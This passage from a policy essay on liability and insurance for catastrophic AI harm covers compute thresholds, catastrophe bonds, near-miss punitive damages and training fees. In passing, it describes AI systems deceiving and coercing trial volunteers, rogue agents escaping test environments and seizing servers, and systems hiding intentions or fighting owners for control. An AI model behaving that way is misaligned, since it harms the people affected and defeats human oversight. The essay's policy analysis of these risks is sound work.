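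The Act counts deaths and injuries from a single event or from all of one developer's models over 12 months, so it could apply without anything most people would call a disaster. If a popular chatbot's medical advice killed two people a week, the total would pass 100 within a year. For most of that year, the first victim's family would not know whether they had to prove negligence, and they might then have to show that the same company's models had killed 99 other people.

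A threshold based on harm also misses accidents that did little damage but could have done a great deal. California officials said the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, the state's 2025 AI safety law (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Loss of control over a model is one of the law's triggers, but only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but has since asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

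Trout's definition could include the intrusion. Victims of a near miss have few losses to claim for, so the main benefit of including one would be that an insurer would have to investigate and could then adjust the premium. But a court applying the words "easily could have" would have to judge an accident that did not happen. Trout suggests narrowing the definition by the size of the loss, the type of technical failure, the kind of weapon involved, or who or what was harmed. A list of specific failures would be easier to apply, and might include an agent leaving its test environment and taking control of someone else's server.

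CSIS points out that a triggering nuclear event is comparatively easy to certify, because one regulator oversees about a hundred reactors in known places. A fault in an AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses that have no regulator in common, and someone would have to notice that the losses had the same cause before the event could be certified.

If one flaw in an AI model caused thousands of losses, somebody would have to decide whether they counted as one event or thousands. After September 11, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center had about $3.5 billion of insurance per event and argued that two planes meant two events. One jury found that most of the insurers before it had agreed to wording that made the attack a single event, while another found that a different group of insurers owed for two. Suppose an AI flaw cost 10,000 businesses $500,000 each, and the developer's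 policy paid up to $100 million per event. The insurer would owe $100 million if the losses were one event, but the whole $5 billion if they were 10,000 events and the policy had no yearly limit.

### What a vague trigger cost Merck

In June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military. NotPetya infected about 40,000 computers at Merck, the American drug company. Merck had $1.75 billion of property insurance against "all risks" and claimed about $1.4 billion. Its insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded "hostile or warlike action" by a government.

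A New Jersey judge ruled for Merck in December 2021, and an appeals court agreed in May 2023. Both courts held that the exclusion was about military action and did not extend to malware that hit a drug company. The trial judge added that insurers knew governments carried out cyberattacks but had kept the old wording. The insurers still contesting the claim, with about $700 million at stake, settled in January 2024, shortly before the state's highest court was due to hear the case. They did not disclose the terms.

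Merck was rich enough to wait six and a half years, but a company with less money might have settled for much less or gone bankrupt. The dispute concerned Merck's own property, not liability to outsiders, but a liability regime with a vague trigger would make similar disputes likely. Insurers' experience of the dispute is one reason for the exclusions that Lloyd's has required since 2023.

Cyber policies may have a similar problem with AI agents. A review of the Hugging Face intrusion, written with input from about 700 corporate security chiefs, advised companies to check how their policies define a "user," according to CSIS. If the word means an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover what a rogue agent does.

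### The 10^26 threshold

The ARCH Act applies only to frontier developers, but the Future of Life Institute has described that limit in two different ways. Its summary covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a hundred trillion trillion). The bill itself applies the threshold to the developer. A developer is covered if it has carried out a training run above the threshold and has a general-purpose model capable of catastrophic harm, even if that model was not the one trained above the threshold.

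This drafting issue took on practical importance in December 2026. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to carry out tasks.

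Under the summary's wording, most of the year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, would fall outside the Act. If one of them caused 100 deaths, the victims' families would have to rely on ordinary law.

As worded, the bill would cover all of Anthropic's sufficiently capable models if the company had ever exceeded the 10^26 threshold. A commenter on the LessWrong post notes that the Mythos and Fable models may have exceeded it, since Kaplan's statement does not rule this out. The bill would not cover a company that had never crossed the threshold, however dangerous its models were, and Kaplan's disclosure suggests that such a company could build a frontier model.

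The bill also leaves unclear whether computation from separate stages of training is added together. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations to train a model on text and another 5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total of 1.2 × 10^26 crosses the threshold, but neither stage does by itself. SB 53 avoids the problem by expressly counting later stages. The ARCH Act's other test, whether the model is capable of catastrophic harm, would exclude almost nothing after an accident, because causing a catastrophe proves that the model was capable of it.

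A lower compute threshold would cover more developers. The European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) note in *Catastrophic Liability* that the European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, such as its test results, its autonomy or how many businesses use it. Designation can cover efficient models that fall below the threshold, but a developer cannot be sure in advance whether it is covered.

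David Sacks objected on November 30 that a proposed American threshold of 10^25 operations would burden smaller developers and help their richer rivals. He put leading models at roughly 10^27, 100 times higher, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakens that comparison, because a model just under 10^26 is less than ten times the proposed threshold.

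OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested another measure, pretraining loss, which tracks how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. He wants developers to use it to pace their own progress, not to decide who is liable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea but points out that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, where models learn much of how to write code and solve science problems. A liability threshold based on it would therefore miss the abilities most relevant to hacking.

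Legislators could also impose strict liability without a threshold, since a court can wait to see how much harm an accident caused. Universities and startups would then be strictly liable too, though most of them could pay very little. But a measurable threshold is hard to avoid for an insurance requirement, because a company has to know before an accident whether it must buy a policy. Whoever sets the threshold will have to keep updating it.

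### Developer or deployer

Trout would make only the developer pay, because it can usually prevent harm most cheaply. In support, Trout cites *The Law and Economics of AI Liability* (2023) by Miriam Buiten, Alexandre de Streel and Martin Peitz, among others. The argument rests on the growing autonomy of AI systems and on the developer often knowing much more about a system than its deployers do. Trout acknowledges that the same literature does not settle whether heavier liability would slow innovation or the adoption of technology that is safer than what it replaces.

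But deployers choose an agent's tools, permissions and tasks. Suppose a delivery company can let its agent change traffic signals or only read traffic data. Full access saves the company $1,000 a year in staff time but exposes outsiders to an expected loss of $3,000 a year. If only the developer is liable, the company will choose full access, even though it does $2,000 more harm than good. The company would turn down full access if the developer charged $3,000 extra for it. Charging extra works if the developer can see which permissions each customer grants and can estimate the risk of each. It does not work for a model that customers run on their own computers.

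Developers' standard contracts shift liability away from developers. CSIS reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found in December 2025 that small and medium businesses end up carrying it. Those businesses control the system's permissions but can't inspect or retrain the model.

Insurers seem to prefer covering companies that control the model. In 2024 AXA XL added generative AI to one of its cyber policies, but only for businesses that develop or run their own models, not for those that use a service such as ChatGPT. CSIS explains that an insurer can check how these businesses trained and tested a model, but that this is much harder to do when the customer rents one. This supports making developers carry the insurance, though it is a weaker reason to free deployers from all liability. A law could let victims claim the full amount from the developer and let the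 developer recover part of it from a deployer that had granted reckless permissions.

### When causation is unclear

Liability is harder to assign when a user is malicious, because courts often treat a deliberate crime as the real cause of the harm. Kierans and colleagues argue from nuclear law that AI companies should remain responsible. They say a reactor operator stays liable for harm that outsiders cause if its security was inadequate. The international nuclear treaties generally make the operator pay for sabotage even if its security was good, because they excuse it for war, civil war or insurrection but not for terrorism.

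A reactor is always a cause of its own meltdown, however, while a terrorist might have managed without the model. Let *p* be the chance that an attack succeeds without the model's help and *q* the chance that it succeeds with it. If the help never makes an attack less likely to succeed, the chance that a successful attack needed it is:

(*q* − *p*) / *q*

If the model raised the chance of success from 60 percent to 80 percent, the probability that it was a necessary cause is 25 percent. That falls short of "more likely than not", so the victims would normally get nothing from the developer. If the model raised the chance from 20 percent to 80 percent, the probability is 75 percent and the developer would owe full damages. A rule of proportional liability would charge the developer 25 percent of the damages in the first case and 75 percent in the second, which tracks the risk better. However,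 nobody is likely to know *p* or *q* precisely.

American courts have occasionally used something like this. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women whose mothers had taken a harmful drug during pregnancy could not find out which company had made the pills. The California Supreme Court let them collect from each manufacturer according to its share of the market. The same approach might help victims who know that an AI agent attacked them but not whose model it ran on. It was fair to the drug companies because their pills were practically identical, but a careful AI developer would object to paying the same rate as a reckless one.

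Open weights raise the question of how far back to trace the cause of a harm. Someone might download a model and cheaply train it to ignore its safeguards. If that person has never carried out a training run above 10^26 operations, the ARCH Act does not apply to them, and the original developer is liable for all harm that was reasonably foreseeable within the five years. The person who removed the safeguards would be liable only under ordinary law.

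The bill also extends liability through distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. A developer could therefore share liability for a rival's model that was distilled from its own without permission. A court might find the connection too remote, since the bill excludes contributions that no reasonable judge or jury could call a proximate cause. Until a court ruled that way, developers would have an extra reason to look for copying and some reason to worry about any they had missed.

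The hardest case may be harm that several agents cause together but none would have caused alone. Automated trading produced an example on May 6, 2010, when the main American stock indexes fell by as much as 9 or 10 percent and recovered most of the loss within the hour. Regulators concluded that a fund company's program had sold about $4.1 billion of futures into an already volatile market, and that other firms' programs had reacted to the selling and to one another. Investigators had complete trading records but were still adding causes five years later, when the Justice Department charged a British trader whose fake orders, it said, had also contributed.

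The ARCH Act's joint liability would not extend to two companies whose separate models cause harm by interacting. Many states have cut back joint liability in their ordinary law, so victims might have to prove each developer's share and collect it separately.

### How Britain pays victims of self-driving cars

Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer of a self-driving car pay the victim first and recover the money later. The victim must show that the car caused the accident while driving itself, but not that its software was defective. The car need only be a partial cause, and the Act treats a chain of related accidents as one. If two self-driving cars collided and hit a cyclist, the cyclist could claim from either car's insurer.

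Once the insurer has settled, anyone who was liable to the victim becomes liable to the insurer to the same extent. The delivery company whose agent caused $5 million of injuries could recover only $200,000 from the developer under its contract. An insurer with the victims' own rights would not be bound by that contract and could pursue the developer for the full $5 million. It would still have to show that the developer was liable to the victims, so these rights would help most when combined with strict liability.

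The 2018 Act also allows an insurer to refuse to pay an owner who altered the car's software against the terms of the policy, or who failed to install an update that the owner should have known was critical to safety. The insurer must still pay other victims, but it can recover the money from the owner.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires an "authorised self-driving entity," typically the manufacturer or the software developer, to answer to regulators for how the car drives. Regulators can fine that company or withdraw its authorization. The Act also protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for most offenses that arise from the way the car drives itself. It does not make manufacturers strictly liable for cars in self-driving mode, although CSIS writes that it does. The insurer still pays compensation under the 2018 Act, and must generally prove a defect or negligence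 to recover the money from the manufacturer.

There is almost no record of how well this works. The 2018 rules took effect in 2021, but the government had not approved any car as automated under them by the time Parliament passed the 2024 Act.

Copying the system for AI agents would require identification and sufficient compulsory cover, both of which British motorists already have. A victim can trace a car's insurer from its number plate, but an agent that breaks into a computer may leave nothing that connects it to a business or a model. British motor policies must cover injuries without limit, which insurers can afford because even a terrible crash injures a limited number of people.

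## Losses too large for any company or insurer to pay

Some AI catastrophes would cost more than insurers will pay, but investors or a government could still cover the losses. Others would cause losses many times larger than the responsible company's assets, or leave no courts to hear a claim.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil says the largest existing insurance policies are about $10 billion. That would cover roughly 1,000 deaths at the $10 million or so that American regulators assign to a life. Weil would treat larger losses as uninsurable at first, but raise the limit for a developer that proved it could buy more coverage.

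### Catastrophe bonds for AI

Investors in catastrophe bonds put up money in advance to cover losses from a specified disaster, and they lose it if the disaster happens. The market for these bonds was worth about $65.6 billion in June 2026, according to Artemis (2026), a news service that tracks it.

Jamaica uses catastrophe bonds to insure against its worst hurricanes. In May 2026 the World Bank issued one that gives the country $200 million of cover for four hurricane seasons. A map divides the island and surrounding waters into 19 boxes, each with an air-pressure threshold. If a storm crosses a box with its central pressure below that threshold, Jamaica receives 30 to 100 percent of the $200 million. The World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026) puts investors' expected loss at 2.48 percent a year and the margin they earn for bearing that risk at 6.75 percent.

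Air pressure is quick to measure, and a payout based on it doesn't require anyone to add up the damage. After Hurricane Melissa hit in October 2025, it took nine days to confirm that the previous bond would pay its full $150 million. But the same bond had paid nothing for Hurricane Beryl in 2024, although the government had declared the whole island a disaster area. The pressure had not fallen low enough, as Fortune's *Hurricane Beryl didn’t trigger a catastrophe bond* (2024) reported. Xuan You's *Beryl Missed, Melissa Paid* calls this mismatch between payout and loss "basis risk", the insurers' term for it.

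AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes similar bonds for frontier developers. Each developer would pay investors a yearly coupon, part of which would depend on a "Catastrophic Risk Index" based on independent audits, so that safer developers paid less. The proposal assumes an expected loss of 2 percent a year and a risk multiple of 4 to 6, because investors charge extra for dangers they don't understand well:

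yearly payment = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% of the cover

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, together they could buy $350 million to $500 million of cover, at most 1 percent of the $50 billion accident in the earlier example. According to the proposal, the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years, still at most 10 percent of that loss.

Investors may also be reluctant to buy AI catastrophe bonds. An AI catastrophe would probably cause AI shares to crash just as bondholders lost their money, whereas a hurricane in Jamaica has little effect on share prices. Cyber risk is the nearest existing comparison. In *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time*, Evans (2026) found that by early September nobody had issued a broadly marketed cyber catastrophe bond in 2026, and attributed this to wider conditions in the insurance market.

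The harder problem is deciding what should trigger payment from a catastrophe bond. Paying only after a court awards damages would be accurate but slow. Paying when losses across the industry passed a set amount would avoid arguments over which model was responsible, but would give each developer less reason to be careful. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorized access to a certain amount of computing power, would be fast but create basis risk, the risk that the payout doesn't match the losses. The Hugging Face intrusion might have triggered such a bond despite its limited damage, while a model that helped terrorists release a disease might not trigger it.

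Jamaica can't influence air pressure, but a developer can influence the trigger, because it decides how to run its agents and keeps many of the records that would show what they did. If it received the money as soon as an agent escaped, it could profit from a harmless escape. AI Frontiers suggests placing the money in escrow after a technical failure and releasing it once a court confirms liability. This would keep the money safe for victims, but they would still have to wait for the court.

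### Punitive damages for near misses

A bond is no help if a catastrophe leaves nobody to pay or collect it. Weil therefore proposes that when a smaller accident shows that a developer risked a catastrophe, courts should charge the developer for that risk through punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. The system struggles to recruit volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and 100 of them each suffer $100,000 of harm. The court finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Split among the 100 victims, that loss would give each of them $20 million in punitive damages, in addition to $100,000 in compensation.

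The same method can fill the gap in the earlier numerical comparison, where strict liability left $80 million a year uncharged because the developer with $20 billion could not pay for all of the $100 billion accident. If the $5 billion accident, which had a 1 percent chance each year, counts as a near miss, the punitive damages should be:

$80 million ÷ 0.01 = $8 billion

With compensation, the developer would owe $13 billion after the smaller accident and could afford to pay it. Its expected cost would rise from $70 million to $150 million a year, which is the full expected loss.

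Punitive damages work only for a developer rich enough to pay the award. If the larger accident did $500 billion of harm, the punitive damages would have to be $48 billion, more than twice what the developer owns. A developer with $2 billion could not pay the compensation for the smaller accident, so punitive damages would add nothing to its incentive.

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024) gives a formula for one plaintiff's punitive damages, *S*:

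*S* = *N* × (*CP* / *CT*) × (*EP* / *EA*)

*N* is the expected harm that nobody could compensate. *CP* is the plaintiff's compensation, and *CT* is the total compensable harm the developer should have expected. *EP* measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is tied to the catastrophe. It is 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10 percent. *EA* is the average of this measure across all compensable harms.

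In the numerical comparison, *N* is $80 million a year, *CT* is $50 million and the victims' combined *CP* is $5 billion, so punitive damages are $8 billion if the last ratio is 1. But Weil also says *CT* is estimated by working out how much harm the system has actually done. Dividing by the actual $5 billion would reduce punitive damages to $80 million. Since the developer would have a 1 percent chance of paying them, its expected cost would be $0.8 million a year instead of $80 million. The drug trial has the same problem, because a $2 billion award covers the whole risk only if such a lawsuit was certain to follow.

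Weil suggests estimating *N* by testing whether a model could cause a particular catastrophe and, if so, how likely it would be to try. Multiplying a 10 percent chance that it could by a 2 percent chance that it would then try gives the 0.2 percent in the drug trial. Adding up the results for several scenarios would give a minimum, because testers will not think of every scenario.

### When precautions don't reduce both harms

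Near-miss damages make a catastrophe less likely only if the precautions that prevent small accidents also help prevent large ones. Suppose a precaution halves the chance of the $5 billion accident but doesn't change the chance of the $100 billion one. It would prevent $25 million of expected harm a year, but if courts kept awarding $8 billion in punitive damages, it would save the developer $65 million a year, so the developer might spend far too much on it. A precaution that halved only the chance of the $100 billion accident would prevent $50 million of expected harm a year but save the developer $10 million.

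Courts could correct this by recalculating the award for each developer. After the second precaution, punitive damages would fall to $4 billion, and the developer would save the full $50 million. After the first precaution, punitive damages would have to rise to $16 billion, because the same catastrophic risk would be spread over half as many accidents. With compensation, the developer would owe $21 billion, more than it has. If it eliminated small accidents altogether, it would never pay punitive damages, even though a catastrophe was as likely as before.

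Some catastrophes may also come without warning, because a system capable enough to hide its intentions might do nothing suspicious until it could do enormous damage. Weil acknowledges this problem but doubts it would be the usual case, because some systems would have narrow goals or try to take control too early. The threat of punitive damages could influence developers before any near miss had happened, as long as they expected that they would probably have one before a catastrophe. If they expected none, the threat would not affect them.

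### Constitutional limits

American courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, so Weil's proposal would require a major change in state law. The Constitution also limits the size of these awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court held that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process. FindLaw's *The Supreme Court’s Recent Bombshell Punitive Damages Decision* notes that the Court suggested an even lower ratio where the compensation is already substantial. The $8 billion award might be acceptable at 1.6 times the compensation, but the award in the drug trial would be 200 times the compensation.

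The U.S. Supreme Court allowed a larger ratio of punitive to actual damages in *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993). An oil and gas company had used a worthless deed to try to win back royalties it had promised. The Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual damages, partly because millions of dollars had been at stake. But the company had acted in bad faith, and the people who sued would have borne the larger loss.

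That last point may be the most serious obstacle for Weil. In *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), which involved a $79.5 million punitive award to a smoker's widow, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a jury may not punish a defendant for injuring people outside the lawsuit, although it may consider those injuries when judging how reprehensible the conduct was. The Court added that the potential harm relevant to punitive damages is potential harm to the plaintiff. Nearly all the potential victims of a $100 billion catastrophe would be outside the lawsuit over a near miss.

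Weil thinks legislation could help by giving developers fair notice of what they might owe. But the Court also objected that a defendant can't contest the claims of people outside the lawsuit and that the jury would have to speculate about those claims. Weil could answer that the award is a charge for taking a risk rather than a punishment for injuring anyone, but no court has accepted that argument for AI. Legislators could instead impose a civil penalty payable to the state, though it would be subject to the Constitution's separate ban on excessive fines.

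### Hanson's foom liability

The economist Robin Hanson had proposed a similar idea in *Foom Liability* (2023). "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very quickly, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson reasoned that a scenario this specific should have many near misses, such as a system that tries to hide its plans and fails. He was less worried about this scenario than many others were, and wanted a rule that would cost little if the danger turned out to be small.

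Developers would be strictly liable and would have to carry insurance. The damages, *D*, would follow a fixed formula:

*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*^*N*

*H* is the harm, and legislators would choose *M* and *F*. *N* here is the number of conditions, out of eight, that contributed to the harm:

- self-improvement
- acting as an agent
- a wide scope of tasks
- intentional deception
- negligent monitoring by the owner
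- greatly changed values
- fighting the owner for control
- stealing other people's property

If *F* were 1.6 and *M* very small, a $5 billion accident involving two of these conditions would cost the developer about $13 billion, the same as under the near-miss calculation. With six conditions, it would cost about $84 billion.

Hanson wanted a formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil objects that it gives every condition the same weight and that many of the conditions are matters of degree, so juries would still have a lot to decide. Hanson's formula also leaves out how likely a catastrophe was, which makes it easier to apply, but the damages could be far above or below the expected loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent believer in the foom scenario, said he could see such a rule helping if every country enforced it.

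### A fee for every training run

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes requiring developers to pay the government a fee for each training run of a model above a size threshold. In return, the government would indemnify them against claims from a disaster. An agency would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do, and surveyed experts, including the developers, would estimate how likely it was.

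Developers would pay the fee whether or not there had been a near miss, so it would also cover catastrophes that come without warning. The fee would rise with "effective compute," the number of training operations multiplied by an efficiency factor. This would address part of the problem with the 10^26 threshold, since more efficient training would no longer make a model look smaller.

A fee based on size alone would not reward care. Trout criticizes the old federal indemnity fee for nuclear reactors because it depended only on a plant's power. Trout mentions individual fees for developers, but the sample survey question covers only the size of the model. To avoid the same fault, the survey would have to cover each developer's precautions.

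### The Bayesian Truth Serum

Developers would have a reason to understate the risk. Trout proposes countering this with the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each respondent answers a question and predicts how everyone else will answer. Respondents earn more if their answer is more common than the group predicted.

Suppose 100 experts estimate the chance that a new model will cause a $100 billion disaster. Forty choose 1 in 500 and 60 choose 1 in 2,000, but they had all predicted a split of 25 to 75. Each person's information score is the natural logarithm of the actual share divided by the predicted share:

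- 1 in 500: ln(40 / 25) ≈ +0.47
- 1 in 2,000: ln(60 / 75) ≈ −0.22

The experts who gave the higher estimate earn a bonus. Prelec's full method also rewards experts for accurately predicting each other's answers. If the government simply averaged the answers, the chance would be 0.11 percent and the fee for this disaster would be $110 million.

Experts do best by answering honestly because each expert's own opinion is evidence of what others think. An expert who has seen worrying test results will suspect that others have seen them too, and will therefore expect the worried answer to be more common than the group predicts. This holds only if the expert believes that most other respondents are answering honestly.

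A developer that gave an estimate of 1 in 2,000 when it believed 1 in 500 would lower the average enough to save $1.5 million. The government could pay a bonus large enough to outweigh this saving, or ignore each developer's own estimate when setting its fee. Under the second method, five developers could still agree to lie to lower one another's fees, and each would save about $6 million. Trout would fine collusion heavily, reward whistleblowers and have independent experts greatly outnumber developers.

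If a developer's own answer is ignored in setting its fee, it might be tempted to exaggerate the risk, since this could raise its rivals' fees. Independent experts who want to slow AI down, or who hope to work for a developer, might also care more about the size of the fee than about the bonus. Trout would also bar participants from surveying experts shortly beforehand, because the method depends on people predicting others' answers from their own private knowledge. But researchers already publish large surveys on AI risk, so respondents would have a fair idea of what others think.

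The method rewards experts for reporting what they believe, but they can all be wrong. If the true chance were 1 in 50 and all 100 experts sincerely chose 1 in 2,000, the fee would be $50 million instead of $2 billion. Larger bonuses would not help, because the experts would already be answering honestly. Prelec's proof also assumes that people start with the same general beliefs and differ only in the evidence they have seen, which poorly describes the disagreement over AI catastrophe.

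### Quadratic funding for safety research

Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research, which each developer has an incentive to let others fund. Weil (2024) agrees in *The limits of liability* that liability alone cannot solve this problem and suggests prizes or other subsidies.

Under quadratic funding, developers would choose which projects to support and the government would add money according to a formula:

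total funding = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + …)²

Each *c* is one developer's contribution. If five developers each gave $1 million to a project, its total funding would be $25 million, of which the government would pay $20 million. If one developer gave $5 million alone, the government would add nothing. The formula favors projects that many developers find useful, which are the ones each developer would otherwise be most likely to leave for the others to fund.

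It is also easy to exploit. Suppose two developers each plan to spend $1 million on a project that only that developer wants. If both instead give $500,000 to each project, each project receives $2 million, and the government pays $2 million in total for research the developers would have funded anyway. One developer could do the same by contributing through several subsidiaries. That is easy to detect, but two companies that trade favors can always claim to want each other's projects.

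Developers might also prefer safety research that improves their products. The formula magnifies their shared mistakes too. A fashionable but useless project with five supporters would get $20 million of public money, while a better project with only one supporter would get none.

### Trout's objections and Weil's defense

Trout makes four objections to near-miss punitive damages, and Weil has at least a partial answer to each.

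| Trout's objection | Weil's answer |
|---|---|
| Such awards would be unprecedented, might violate due process and would change all of tort law | Courts probably won't adopt them, but legislators could |
| Accidents that are closely related to a catastrophe may be hard to find | This is possible, and other policies would then be needed, but there is no strong reason to expect it |
| Courts' estimates of the risk would be improvised and inconsistent, and would ignore much of the available information | Every policy needs such an estimate, and a jury makes it after seeing how a system failed |
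| The signal to developers would be so indirect that they might rather spend money on lawyers than on safety | Errors matter little if they are not biased, and compulsory insurance would turn the threat into an immediate cost |

Weil's third answer is weaker than it looks, because the award should reflect what the developer could have known when it deployed the system. A jury must not treat the failure as proof that the risk was always high, although the failure may still reveal something that proper testing would have found. On the fourth point, an insurer would have to predict both the accident and the jury's estimate of a catastrophe that never happened, so it would probably charge a high premium or refuse cover.

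Weil also has a good objection to charging developers in advance. A tax works well for carbon dioxide because every ton does the same damage, but two AI systems of the same size can carry very different risks. Near-miss damages would at least fall on a developer whose system had failed. Trout's fee works better when a catastrophe comes without warning, and it avoids the limits on punitive damages. A government could combine parts of both approaches by raising a developer's fee after each near miss.

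### Can any price cover extinction?

If each life is valued at $10 million, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, without counting future generations. A developer should then pay $80 billion for creating a 1 in 1 million chance of extinction. Weil gives the example of a company with a 50 percent chance of making $100 billion and a 1 in 1 million chance of destroying the world. Its expected gain is $50 billion, so it would go ahead if it paid nothing for the risk and stop if it had to pay the full $80 billion.

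The developer with $20 billion could afford this price only if its risk was below 1 in 4 million. No test or survey can reliably tell a risk of 1 in 4 million from one of 1 in 4,000, which would cost $20 trillion. A correct price would in effect ban any developer that could not prove its system extraordinarily safe, while an estimate a thousand times too low would let a very dangerous project go ahead. A LessWrong post, also called *Foom Liability*, describes an initial impression that Hanson's rule was close to a total ban, but goes on to favor the rule over a pause, with required insurance of $10 billion to $100 billion. That much insurance would make developers think harder about smaller disasters, but it is tiny compared with the cost of extinction.

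The economist Martin Weitzman explained in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that a limit is safer than a price when regulators are unsure how companies will respond and a small excess would do disproportionate harm. Extinction is an extreme case because nobody would be left to correct the price, or to pay or receive compensation. For this risk, a ban on systems that developers cannot show to be safe is more dependable than a fee or damages award based on a guess.

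A ban would still require regulators to define which systems are too dangerous, using the same poor evidence. Weil concedes that only a global ban on models above some level of capability could ensure safety, but thinks that such a ban would be extraordinarily difficult to enforce and that liability would be much easier to introduce. However, developers could also avoid liability and training fees by moving to a country that imposes neither.
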